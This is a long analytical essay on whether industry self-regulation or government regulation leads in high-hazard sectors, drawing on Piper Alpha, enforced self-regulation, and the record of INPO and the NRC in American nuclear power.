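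The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1989, after the law was passed, but this does not prove that the law produced the code. The Canadian original was older than both, and Bhopal had put pressure on companies as well as legislators. The law's effect on accountability is more certain, because companies that joined the American code already had to publish figures that outsiders could compare with their promises.

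### How a voluntary scheme can keep a law away

Self-regulation can pre-empt a law by reducing demand for it. In an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Neil Malhotra explained that firms may try to convince citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving a problem themselves, so that strict regulation seems unnecessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

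An invented example shows how such a scheme can do some good and still leave the public worse off. A law would cost an industry 50m a year and prevent 100m of harm. A voluntary scheme would cost 10m and prevent 20m of harm if every firm joined. If only half joined, it would cost 5m and prevent 10m. If the law passes, firms pay for both, but the scheme prevents no further harm.

| | No scheme | All firms join | Half the firms join |
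|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 60% | 20% | 55% |
| Industry's expected yearly cost | 30m | 20m | 32.5m |
| Expected yearly harm prevented | 60m | 36m | 59.5m |

The industry saves 10m if every firm joins, but loses money if only half do. Each firm would still like the others to pay, since it avoids the law whether or not it joins. The scheme harms the public because it makes the law so much less likely. If full membership reduced the chance of a law only to 50 per cent, the expected harm prevented would stay at 60m. But the industry's expected cost would then be 35m, so preventing the law would no longer be a reason to set up the scheme.

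Egorov and Harstad (2017) reached a more mixed result in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which uses a mathematical model of firms, activists and a regulator. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saved administrative costs but also caused delays. Firms regulated themselves to prevent or end a boycott when there was no active regulator, and to pre-empt public regulation when there was one.

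*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* points out that researchers have seldom studied how voluntary schemes affect what voters want. Internal governance can also influence public law, because when companies announce a change in their practices, some people become more willing to support a law requiring it, depending on their politics.

Firms may make the same promises whether they are preparing for a law or offering a substitute for one. Their lobbying is better evidence of their purpose. Strine notes that technology companies have professed ethical commitments while working behind the scenes against effective regulation. A firm preparing for a law would support a bill that made its commitments binding, and would give the authorities results they could use to write and enforce it. If firms cut back their safety work after a bill failed, that would suggest they had kept it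 up because of the threat of legislation.

A scheme's effect may differ from its purpose. API argued for a narrower standard than OSHA's, yet its own recommended practice helped prepare for the law. Showing that a scheme replaced a law requires knowing what legislators would have passed without it. Comparing similar industries or states with and without a scheme can help, although a law may already have been less likely where a scheme was adopted. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues avoid that problem, but they measure support for regulation, not whether a law passes.

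## The view that each works only in combination with the other

On a third view, firms and governments keep reshaping each other, so it is a mistake to ask which came first. The American process safety standard of 1992 suggests this, since OSHA's inspections influenced the industry's advice and OSHA then drew on that advice. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) call the relationship between state regulation and self-regulation a "symbiosis" and think it inevitable. One of their examples is the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for American business transactions. Its drafter, Karl Llewellyn, wanted the law to adopt the best commercial practice. Businesses would then refine their practice under the law, and courts would use the refined practice to interpret the law.

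To show that neither internal governance nor external regulation works alone, one must show that each supplies something the other lacks, not just that each influences the other. Some of Ayres and Braithwaite's evidence comes from Braithwaite's time with inspectors. He often saw safety directors at coal mines, or directors of nursing at nursing homes, take an inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office thought too expensive to fix, and point to the files that proved it. One nursing home administrator said of the inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." The inspectors learned about hazards they might never have found, and the managers gained an ally against their own bosses. These are anecdotes, but Ayres and Braithwaite say that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely leave without a useful tip from someone on the staff.

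### Enforced self-regulation

Braithwaite's design for combining the two is called enforced self-regulation. It works as follows:

1. The government orders each company to write rules for its own operations.
2. The regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after unions and other public interest groups have had a chance to comment.
3. The company sets up its own inspection group to enforce the rules, independent of the managers who run production.
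4. Government inspectors mainly check whether this group is independent and tough enough.
5. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator or face prosecution.
6. Anyone who breaks the approved rules breaks the law, even though the company wrote them.

The company does most of the inspecting because insiders can find things that outsiders miss. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a medical director at a drug company who suspected that a scientist had run 10 trials and invented the results of another 90. The director could quietly check how many animals had left the store and how much of the drug was gone. If a government inspector had asked the same questions, the scientist might have become alarmed and poured the amount needed for the other 90 trials down the sink.

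A company that can find its own violations may still prefer to ignore them, so the duty to tell the regulator when managers overrule its compliance group matters most. The group's routine reports would stay confidential as long as managers acted on them. This would hide some violations from the regulator, but Ayres and Braithwaite thought the company's inspectors would write less frankly if they expected outsiders to read their reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already accepted a similar argument about the internal quality units it required in drug-testing laboratories.

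No industry had the whole scheme in 1992, but American coal mining had part of it. Mine operators wrote their own plans for supporting the roof, and once the government approved a plan, breaking it was an offence. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received a 60-day prison sentence for failing to follow a roof plan.

### The pyramid of sanctions

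Firms will take such a scheme seriously only if they believe the regulator will act. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that the regulator start with persuasion, move to harsher measures only when a firm resists, and ease off when the firm starts to cooperate. In their example, the steps are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally permanent loss of the licence. They draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom.

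The middle steps are meant to make the threat believable. A regulator whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows this. With smaller sanctions available, the regulator can answer each refusal with one it would actually impose.

A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. It begins with self-regulation and rises to enforced self-regulation, then to detailed government rules with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and finally to rules with automatic punishment. A trade association has a reason to discipline a defiant member, because that member's conduct could bring stricter rules on everyone. If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, self-regulation works best when the state could replace it with something harsher.

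The evidence for this is suggestive. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, one group of agencies had enormous powers, such as closing a business or stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. The study could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals. Some may have frightened companies into compliance, while others may have become too friendly with them.

Ayres and Braithwaite knew that cooperation could lead to this kind of capture, and wanted to give public interest groups a formal role in regulation to prevent it. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underestimate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, so their proposals probably won't make regulation serve the public better. The pyramid also requires a state strong enough to escalate enforcement. Braithwaite's later summary on his website, *Responsive regulation*, acknowledges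 that poor countries struggle to do this against powerful corporations, and proposes a pyramid of "networked escalation" for them.

### When it makes sense to require a plan

Enforced self-regulation is a demanding form of management-based regulation because it requires a regulator to approve the firm's plan, which other forms do not always do. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when requiring firms to plan is likely to work better than the alternatives. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, a regulator can specify the equipment they must use. If the regulator can easily measure the harm, it can set a limit and let firms decide how to meet it. Requiring a plan makes most sense when firms differ widely and the harm is hard to measure.

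Chemical accidents fit this description. OSHA's standard covers more than 25,000 sites whose processes differ widely, and serious accidents are so rare that a plant's clean record is weak evidence that it is safe.

Coglianese and Lazer also asked what the regulator has to enforce. A firm will plan voluntarily if it expects the benefits to exceed the cost. It will then carry out the plan voluntarily only if the benefits of doing so also exceed the cost. Each condition may or may not hold, which gives four possibilities.

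| Would the firm plan anyway? | Would it carry out the plan anyway? | What the regulator must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Firms that join the European Commission's voluntary environmental management scheme |
| No | Yes | Planning | A Massachusetts law on reducing toxic chemicals |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan | A firm that studies its waste to save money, but finds that the clean-up would cost more than it saves |
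| No | No | Both | Food safety |

The Massachusetts law requires firms to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to adopt them. Even so, about 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. For high-hazard plants, however, the bottom row is probably the usual case, because the most valuable precautions may never save the firm as much as they cost.

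Enforcing the plan can also discourage a firm from making one. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, planning has a 10 per cent chance of finding an improvement worth $1m to the firm. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If planning also has a 10 per cent chance of finding a problem that only the public would benefit from fixing, and the regulator would make the firm spend $2m on it, the expected gain becomes an expected loss of $100,000 (0.1 × $1m − 0.1 × $2m). The firm is then better off not planning.

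If planning cost $50,000, the expected penalty for not planning would have to exceed $150,000. Even then, the firm's cheapest response would be a plan that fails to find the $2m problem. The regulator therefore has to be able to judge whether the firm has done an analysis and how good it is. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, use the term "meta-regulator" for a government in this position, which directs firms to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee how well they do it.

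### Piper Alpha and the safety case

A safety case requires the operator to go beyond producing a plan and argue in writing that its plant is safe. A regulator then accepts or rejects the argument. The best-known example is British offshore oil.

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental Petroleum, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the disaster probably began when a pump failed and the night shift started another, unaware that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve and put a temporary cover over the opening. Flammable liquid leaked out. Occidental had a permit system to prevent this kind of mistake, but its staff did not follow it properly. A government inspector had visited the platform weeks earlier without discovering the problem. Cullen thought the inspections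 were too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

His report, published in November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy, which also oversaw oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Operators would have to submit a safety case for every installation. Rules from 1984 already required major chemical sites on land to submit similar reports under the European Seveso Directive.

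The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 required the operator to produce a safety case that described the installation and showed that its management system could ensure compliance with safety law and that it had adequate arrangements for audits. The operator also had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks, and show that it had reduced them as far as was reasonably practicable. In British law, "reasonably practicable" means that a firm must take a precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The operator also had to show that people could shelter from fire and smoke while they waited to escape.

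The Health and Safety Executive had to assess each operator's safety case and decide whether to accept it. After the transitional period, an operator could not legally run an installation without an accepted case. It also had to follow the procedures in its case, so inspectors could compare them with what happened on the platform. The operator remained responsible for safety even after its case was accepted. Further rules in 1996 required independent, competent people to verify the equipment that mattered most for preventing or surviving a major accident.

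Piper Alpha supports the third view because the company's controls and the government's inspections had both failed. The new regime tried to use each to fix the other. Companies had to explain their controls in a safety case to a regulator that could refuse permission to operate, and this gave inspectors a detailed account to test. Later North Sea accident figures cannot isolate the effect of the safety case, because Britain changed the regulator and the rules at about the same time and companies were already improving their platforms after the fire.

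### What an industry can do for itself

Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, looked beyond the relationship between one firm and one regulator to what firms can do together. They argued that an industry body can build an "industrial morality", shared standards by which managers judge their own and one another's conduct. It can also make responsibility part of ordinary work, for example by assigning duties and making firms report on their performance. Managers may then come to think they ought to comply, a motive beyond the economic ones in the earlier example of the ten firms. But Gunningham and Rees thought most industries would still need backing from the state or third parties.

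*Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) argues that large chemical companies had a strong reason to improve their competitors' conduct, because the public blamed the whole industry for any firm's accident. Smaller firms had less to lose and could leave the others to pay for improvements. Even the large companies were under pressure to make short-term profits. Gunningham therefore recommended government involvement and several kinds of outside oversight.

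Gunningham (1998), in *Environmental Management Systems and Community Participation*, lists features of the chemical industry that help it regulate itself. Outsiders can usually trace pollution or an accident to a particular plant, trade associations have real influence over their members, and large companies can put pressure on the smaller firms they trade with. But some of the features he lists depend on people outside the industry, such as governments that could tighten the law, and neighbours and unions with a reason to complain. Even an industry this well suited to self-regulation therefore relies partly on outside pressure.

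### Checking paper

The main objection to these designs is that a regulator who reviews plans may end up checking only paperwork. American food safety regulation partly supports this objection. Rules from the 1990s required food processors to identify where contamination could occur and to write plans for controlling it. Coglianese and Lazer report that the FDA could inspect fish processors only once a year. In about half the visits, the product line chosen for inspection was not running, so the inspector could only review documents. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply.

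More inspectors did not solve the problem in the meat industry. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every plant, but they could generally judge only whether a firm was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans.

The firm's own staff may not even have written the document. *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* (Le Coze and Journé, 2024) reports that consultants in France very often write the safety cases for hazardous sites. Inspectors can demand a review by another expert, but the operator chooses and hires that expert too. In American coal mines in the early 1990s, about 90 per cent of dust control plans were questionnaires that the regulator supplied and the company filled in. A questionnaire may be fine for a routine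 hazard, but it makes little use of the company's special knowledge, which was the reason for asking the company to write a plan.

Supporters can reply that the regulator need not rely on paperwork alone. The Department of Agriculture also tested meat for dangerous bacteria, which its traditional inspections by sight and smell could not detect. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep some direct government inspection and include workers in the company's inspection group. They report that protests by local miners sometimes made the regulator withdraw its approval of a roof plan, presumably because the miners had to work under the roof. Inspection without plans can also be superficial, as it was on Piper Alpha.

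This reply is convincing when someone can test the product, or when workers can see the danger and are free to speak. It is weaker for rare disasters, where a bad plan and a good one may produce the same results for decades. But difficulty in measuring results is also one of the main reasons for requiring a plan. A regulator that can't judge a plan by its results needs people who could have written it, and such people often work for the companies it regulates.

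### Three disputed questions

People who hold the three views could accept most of this history and still disagree about three things. One is whether competitors will expose and punish one another, as they must if firms are to lead. Those who put public law first doubt it, while Ayres and Braithwaite expect it mainly when the alternative is a harsher regulator.

They also disagree about whether codes without penalties change conduct. A company can sign a code because it already behaves well or wants to appear to, so researchers need to check whether members improve more than similar firms that did not join.

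The last dispute is about who is accountable when a firm carries out public tasks, such as writing the rules or inspecting the plant. After an accident, the firm may say the regulator approved its arrangements, and the regulator may say it relied on what the firm told it. Dividing the work may make the plant safer, but each may be able to blame the other unless the law also specifies who must produce the evidence and who can punish a failure.

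## Nuclear power and whether firms can police one another without a regulator

American companies that run nuclear plants have inspected and graded one another since 1980 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, as Camacho (2026) reports for E&E News in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. If companies in any industry will expose and punish one another's failings, nuclear companies should. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has regulated the same plants throughout, so INPO's record is direct evidence of what companies can do alongside a regulator, and only indirect evidence of what they would do without one.

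### Who moved first in 1979

The companies announced INPO four months before the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, issued its report. So although INPO looks like the industry's reply to the Commission's recommendation that it police itself, the companies had already announced it.

Utilities began to organise within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident on 28 March 1979. According to the National Academies, a committee of eight senior utility executives took charge of the industry's response in April. William Lee of Duke Power, INPO's first chairman, told the NRC's commissioners at a March 1980 meeting that the idea of a body to help companies "focus on safety" dated from April and May 1979 (transcript in NRC, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980).

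Meanwhile, Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's Lessons Learned Task Force, sent the industry's planners the task force's short-term recommendations on 31 July. Several of them concerned plant operations. In *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives*, Mattson (1979) told the commissioners that the planners expected to open by January 1980 but still had to convince the chief executives of 250 utilities. The Kemeny Commission reported at the end of October. In a letter to a congressman, an NRC commissioner (NRC, 1979) recalled that on 1 November the agency had had the report for only "a very few days".

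| Date | The companies | Public authorities |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | Form a committee of executives | President Carter appoints the Kemeny Commission |
| June 1979 | Announce plans for a national institute | |
| July 1979 | | NRC task force issues short-term recommendations |
| October 1979 | | NRC task force issues its final report; Kemeny Commission reports |
| December 1979 | Found INPO | Carter asks the industry to set safety standards and monitor compliance |
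| February 1980 | INPO makes its first pilot visit to a utility | NRC ends its pause on licences for fuel loading and low-power tests |
| May 1980 | INPO completes its first official evaluation | |
| August 1980 | | NRC issues its first full-power licence since the accident |

These dates partly support the view that firms lead. The companies proposed common standards and independent evaluations before the Kemeny Commission recommended them, and the Commission suggested the "recently created" INPO as a body that might provide them. Lee said that Carter's call for a commitment to safety beyond compliance could have come from INPO's first written plan. But the companies made their decision while a presidential commission was investigating them and the NRC was working out new requirements, so they had good reason to expect that others would act if they did not.

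If the utilities hoped INPO would prevent new rules, it did not. The NRC tightened its requirements for training, testing and licensing operators. It also set up an office to study operating data from every plant and required each utility to plan for evacuating people within ten miles. Mattson told the commissioners that he supported INPO, so the agency evidently did not see it as a rival. Lee gave a different reason for creating INPO. He said the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation" and had learned that this was wrong.

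### How INPO works

Loftness (1979), of the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute, sent the industry's plan to the NRC's chairman in September 1979. The *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (INPO) proposed that teams of four to six people visit plants about once a year to examine their management, operating practices, maintenance, training, radiation controls and emergency preparations. INPO would have a staff of about 200 and cost $11m a year.

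Some of the evaluators come on loan from other utilities. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral and the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*, wanted people with operating experience to serve for one or two years. They would then take what they had learned from seeing good and bad plants back to their own utilities, which was one way to spread the kind of warning that had failed to get through before Three Mile Island. By the summer of 1980, INPO had identified 80 areas of plant operations in which evaluators needed written criteria to judge plants against, and had drafted criteria for 39 of them (INPO 1980).

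*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, by the economists Taylor and Wolak (2012), describes how INPO shares its evaluation reports. At first INPO circulated them throughout the industry. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, read dozens of them for his book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He noticed how tactful they were and concluded that INPO was softening its criticism because chief executives were nervous about what such reports might do to them. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, said this made discussion of a plant's problems more candid.

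INPO graded plants from 1, the best, to 5. At a closed annual meeting, its president showed all the chief executives each utility's grades. One chief executive, who called this "management by embarrassment", told Rees that those whose plants earned a 1 received praise and a plaque, while those with a 4 or 5 sat uneasily through a frank discussion of their problems.

Most of the people who run INPO are executives of the utilities it grades. Its founders considered appointing directors from outside the industry, but decided that utilities would not accept such a board as legitimate. Outsiders sat instead on a council that advised the executives but did not make decisions. In 1980 the council included two former members of the Kemeny Commission.

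INPO also accredits the companies' training programmes. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the NRC had "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak" to INPO in this area. Delegating to INPO differs from delegating to a firm's own employees because INPO answers to all the firms, so a company that wants lenient accreditation has to get it from its peers.

Insurance gives INPO a financial sanction. In August 1979 the planners expected that companies would have to take part in INPO before joining a new mutual insurance scheme. Policyholders own a mutual insurer, so each utility helps pay for the others' losses. Lee told the NRC in 1980 that INPO would certify which utilities were eligible for cover against the cost of buying replacement power after an accident. That insurer became Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers the utilities' own losses, while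 the Price-Anderson Act deals with claims from the public.

A mutual insurer can give a firm a reason to pay for a control that mostly benefits others. In the earlier invented example, the control left the firm 8m a year worse off but saved its nine competitors 9m between them. An insurer that charged the firm slightly more than 8m a year for lacking the control would persuade it to adopt the control. Like a regulator's fine, the charge works only if an evaluator notices that the control is missing. The charge also leaves out most of the harm to the public, which neither the firm nor the insurer would have to pay for.

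### Peach Bottom

INPO cannot order a plant to shut down. Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the utility Philadelphia Electric, was the hardest test of what INPO can do instead.

An INPO evaluation found that the plant's managers were unwilling to enforce standards and that head office gave too little support for change. A second evaluation a year later also found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to Philadelphia Electric's chief executive and met privately with him and other executives. Another evaluation still found many problems.

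On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down Peach Bottom, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO formed an industry panel to deal with the plant, and the panel harshly criticised the company's senior management. In 1988, with the plant still shut, the company's board brought about the early retirement of its top managers. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and the NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

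Taylor and Wolak use Peach Bottom to show that INPO can enforce its recommendations against a company that resists them, but they leave out the NRC's shutdown order. INPO had seen that management was the problem, but its warnings achieved little while the plant could still run. The shutdown cost the company money every day, which gave the board a reason to listen. But the order alone did not specify which executives to replace, and the board could not easily dismiss criticism from other nuclear executives as coming from officials who had never run a plant.

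Taylor and Wolak also say that INPO has several times pressed owners to shut plants, delay starting them or change their managers. A case in which a company complied before the NRC took any interest would be better evidence of INPO's independent power than Peach Bottom is.

### Hostages of each other

The title of Rees's book comes from Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, who told other nuclear executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Electricity can come from other sources, so an accident at one plant might lead the public to close them all. Every company therefore has a reason to care how well the others run their plants. This explanation requires only self-interest, whereas Rees and Gunningham later wrote about how an industry can develop shared moral standards.

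Self-policing through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also requires someone who can close the plants. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government decided to give up nuclear power. An accident at one company threatens the others mainly because voters and governments may respond by closing their plants, even if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not threaten to. INPO is therefore weak evidence that an industry would police itself if the state could not act against it.

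Taylor and Wolak argue that American banks never developed anything similar before the 2008 financial crisis partly because governments regard finance as essential. Banks could therefore expect the industry to survive one firm's disaster, so they had less reason to watch one another. Bank regulators were also too lenient. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages, had officials' support while they took excessive risks. Fannie Mae found jobs for politicians' friends and relatives, and paid well-known economists for work that played down the danger to taxpayers.

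Nuclear companies also had less to gain from taking risks. For most of INPO's early history, state or federal regulators set the price of their electricity, so running an unsafe plant for a few more days brought little extra profit. Taylor and Wolak thought a financial version of INPO was worth studying, but they listed so many differences between the nuclear and financial industries that the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Most utilities in 1979 also served separate areas, so unlike banks and most developers of new technology, they could share what they knew without losing customers to one another.

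The incentives in nuclear power have changed since then, because more plants now sell into wholesale markets. Taylor and Wolak put a plant's variable cost at about $15 per megawatt-hour and the usual wholesale price at $50 to $60. In the summer of 2011 the price in Texas reached $3,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn about $40,000 an hour above its variable cost at a price of $55, but almost $3m at $3,000. An owner with a doubtful valve would be much more tempted to keep the reactor running at the higher price, and the fear of a shared disaster would have to outweigh much more money than it did under regulated prices.

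### What the performance figures can show

American plants have become much more reliable. The capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that a plant produces, averaged less than 50 per cent in the early 1970s and almost 91 per cent in 2010. Taylor and Wolak also cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before it. The plants that had been most at risk improved the most. INPO's own index of plant performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

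These figures fit the claim that INPO works, since it puts the most pressure on the companies it ranks lowest. But the NRC imposed new requirements at the same time, and no group of American plants was subject to only one of the two. The weakest plants may also have improved most because their problems were the easiest to fix, or because a few unusually bad years are often followed by better ones.

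Other changes also made plants more productive. Ownership became more concentrated, and the number of companies operating plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012. Some state regulators began to reward high output. Under a 1988 agreement, for instance, the owner of California's Diablo Canyon plant received a fixed price well above the plant's running cost for all the electricity it produced. Wholesale markets later gave owners a similar reason to keep plants running. Camacho mentions 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That finding depends on the model's estimate of what would have happened without INPO.

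Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. The two often go together, since a badly maintained plant breaks down more often. But a company can raise its output for a while by putting off an inspection that would require a shutdown.

The absence of another core meltdown is only weak evidence that INPO has made reactors safer. In an invented example, 100 reactors run for 40 years, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of no serious accidents is about 45 per cent. If INPO halved the risk, that chance would rise to about 67 per cent. A clean record is fairly likely in both cases, so it does little to show whether INPO reduced the risk.

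### Davis-Besse and the regulation of management

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure cooling water. INPO had been evaluating American plants for more than twenty years, and the NRC had its own inspectors at the site. In late 2001 the NRC had let the owner run the reactor for several weeks past the inspection date the agency had proposed. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group, says that managers at Davis-Besse and at the Millstone plant in Connecticut ignored or punished workers who raised concerns, and that this led to severe safety problems.

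Peers from other plants ought to be good at finding this sort of failure, because they know from experience what a healthy plant is like. But INPO's reports are confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to establish how well its evaluators did. Ellis may be right that secrecy makes the reports franker, and Ayres and Braithwaite expected the same of a company's own inspectors. However, people who live near a plant cannot see its grade, and a company whose plant gets a 4 has to explain itself only to other companies in the industry. Those companies also have a reason to keep bad news about any plant from the public.

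The NRC had long avoided judging how companies were managed. *Social Scientists in an Adversarial Environment* (Wellock, 2021) describes the agency's conviction that it should regulate "power plants not people". Officials feared that if they interfered in a company's business, its managers would stop feeling responsible for safety. Three Mile Island and later mishaps led the agency to judge management anyway, and relations with the industry became highly adversarial. To make its judgements objective, the NRC added behavioural experts to the teams that reviewed plants and paid scholars at national laboratories and a dozen universities to measure how organisation affected accident risk. It gave up this research in the mid-1990s, when the results were inconclusive and the industry objected.

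The NRC then turned to numerical indicators of plant performance, which were less controversial. After Davis-Besse it brought back some qualitative findings from the earlier research, while still trying not to manage the plants itself. The essay *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), which discusses Wellock's work, concludes that the NRC has "almost no ability" to oversee and enforce standards of safety culture and management, partly because organisational failures are hard to include in the agency's risk calculations. That conclusion is harsher than Wellock's. He thinks the NRC's oversight became stable only once it made room for expertise on safety culture.

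INPO's evaluators, by contrast, examined management from the start. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO therefore supplied something the regulator lacked, as people who think neither works without the other would expect. It also means there may be no public body well placed to correct INPO when it misjudges a company's managers.

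Critics think the NRC did not do its own part well either. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), charged that the agency had let significant safety problems fester for nearly twenty years. If that is right, INPO may deserve more of the credit for the improvement in those years. But POGO was campaigning for tougher regulation, and the NRC did shut Peach Bottom.

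### Japan before Fukushima

Japan offers a rough test of what industry bodies can achieve when the regulator is weak. Before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After a fatal accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura in 1999, nuclear companies set up a network to review one another's safety. In 2005 they made it part of a larger body, the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, which also carried out peer reviews.

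In 2008 staff at Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, received an estimate that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres. The company did not build defences against a wave that size, and neither its peers nor the regulator made it do so. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and found that the regulators had served the industry's interests instead of the public's.

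Japanese companies were hostages of each other too. After the accident, every reactor in the country eventually shut, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. This shared risk had not been enough to make the companies police Tokyo Electric effectively. That counts against the hostage explanation as a complete account of INPO, though it leaves open whether the Japanese companies lacked a strong regulator, a better-designed industry body or a recent accident to frighten them.

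In 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with an independent one, and the companies replaced their safety institute. Any improvement since then could be due to either change, as was also true in the United States after 1979.

### Start-ups outside INPO

New reactor companies are now deciding whether to join INPO. In April 2026 Camacho found that, of the nine companies in a US Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources was taking part in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, which is not full membership. The department authorises the pilot reactors itself, so they can start up without an NRC licence.

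Of the other eight, Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026, and Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might. Radiant and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying what they planned, and Antares and Valar Atomics did not reply. Many start-ups still have only designs on paper, and INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors. Elsewhere in the industry, INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with five.

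TerraPower, an advanced reactor company, has since gone further, joining INPO as an operating member in July, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). It began building its first plant, in Wyoming, in April and plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. TerraPower was already in INPO's supplier programme and was not one of the nine pilot companies, so the question about them remains. They may not have long to decide, since five reactor designs started their first chain reactions between June and early November, according to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

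A start-up has less reason to join INPO than an established utility does. It has no fleet of older plants to lose if another company has an accident, and it has not seen how INPO's advice can save money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10m, but a start-up with no operating plant does not face that cost. Established utilities have a great deal to lose from a start-up's accident, but they cannot make start-ups join. They can offer help and invite the newcomers onto an advisory committee. Insurers may have more influence, since they use INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

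Meanwhile, the NRC is cutting back its oversight. Nuclear News reported that in March 2026 it approved a reduced inspection programme and finished new rules for licensing advanced reactors. POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026) reports a speech in which Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's trade association, said the changes would cut routine inspections by 40 per cent and that the NRC had cut some review times by more than half. Nieh has defended the plan for fewer inspections by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture.

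That argument is reasonable for plants with a long record in INPO, although they built that record while the NRC was inspecting them more. Companies that have not joined INPO have no such record, so the argument is a poor one for them. Aalo's adviser said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the company did not yet understand how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. If the NRC relies on the industry's own checks while new companies wait to see what the NRC requires, some reactors could end up with little oversight from either the industry or the NRC.

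INPO also has a formal public role. The NRC and INPO jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (May 2026), the country's latest account of its nuclear safety to other governments under a treaty. Like the 2022 report, it includes a section by INPO on the industry's work. Helping the country answer to other governments weakens INPO's case for keeping its grades from the public.

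### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence probably already exists in INPO's files. If INPO released its grades and reports that are more than, say, ten years old to independent researchers, the researchers could compare them with the NRC's findings from the same months. They could look for plants that INPO graded poorly before the NRC noticed a problem, and check whether those plants improved. They could also see what INPO told the owners of Davis-Besse before 2002. Old reports would embarrass fewer people than new ones, though evaluators might still write more cautiously if they knew their reports would eventually be released.

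The NRC's cuts could provide a better test if it introduced them gradually. It could randomly choose half the plants for fewer inspections and leave the other half unchanged for several years. All the plants would belong to INPO, so a difference between the groups would show what the additional inspections add. The NRC would need to compare the groups on a measure that does not depend on the number of inspections, such as automatic shutdowns, because inspectors would find fewer violations at plants they visited less. It would also need to inspect every plant equally thoroughly at the end. If the groups did equally well, INPO could probably take over some routine checking.

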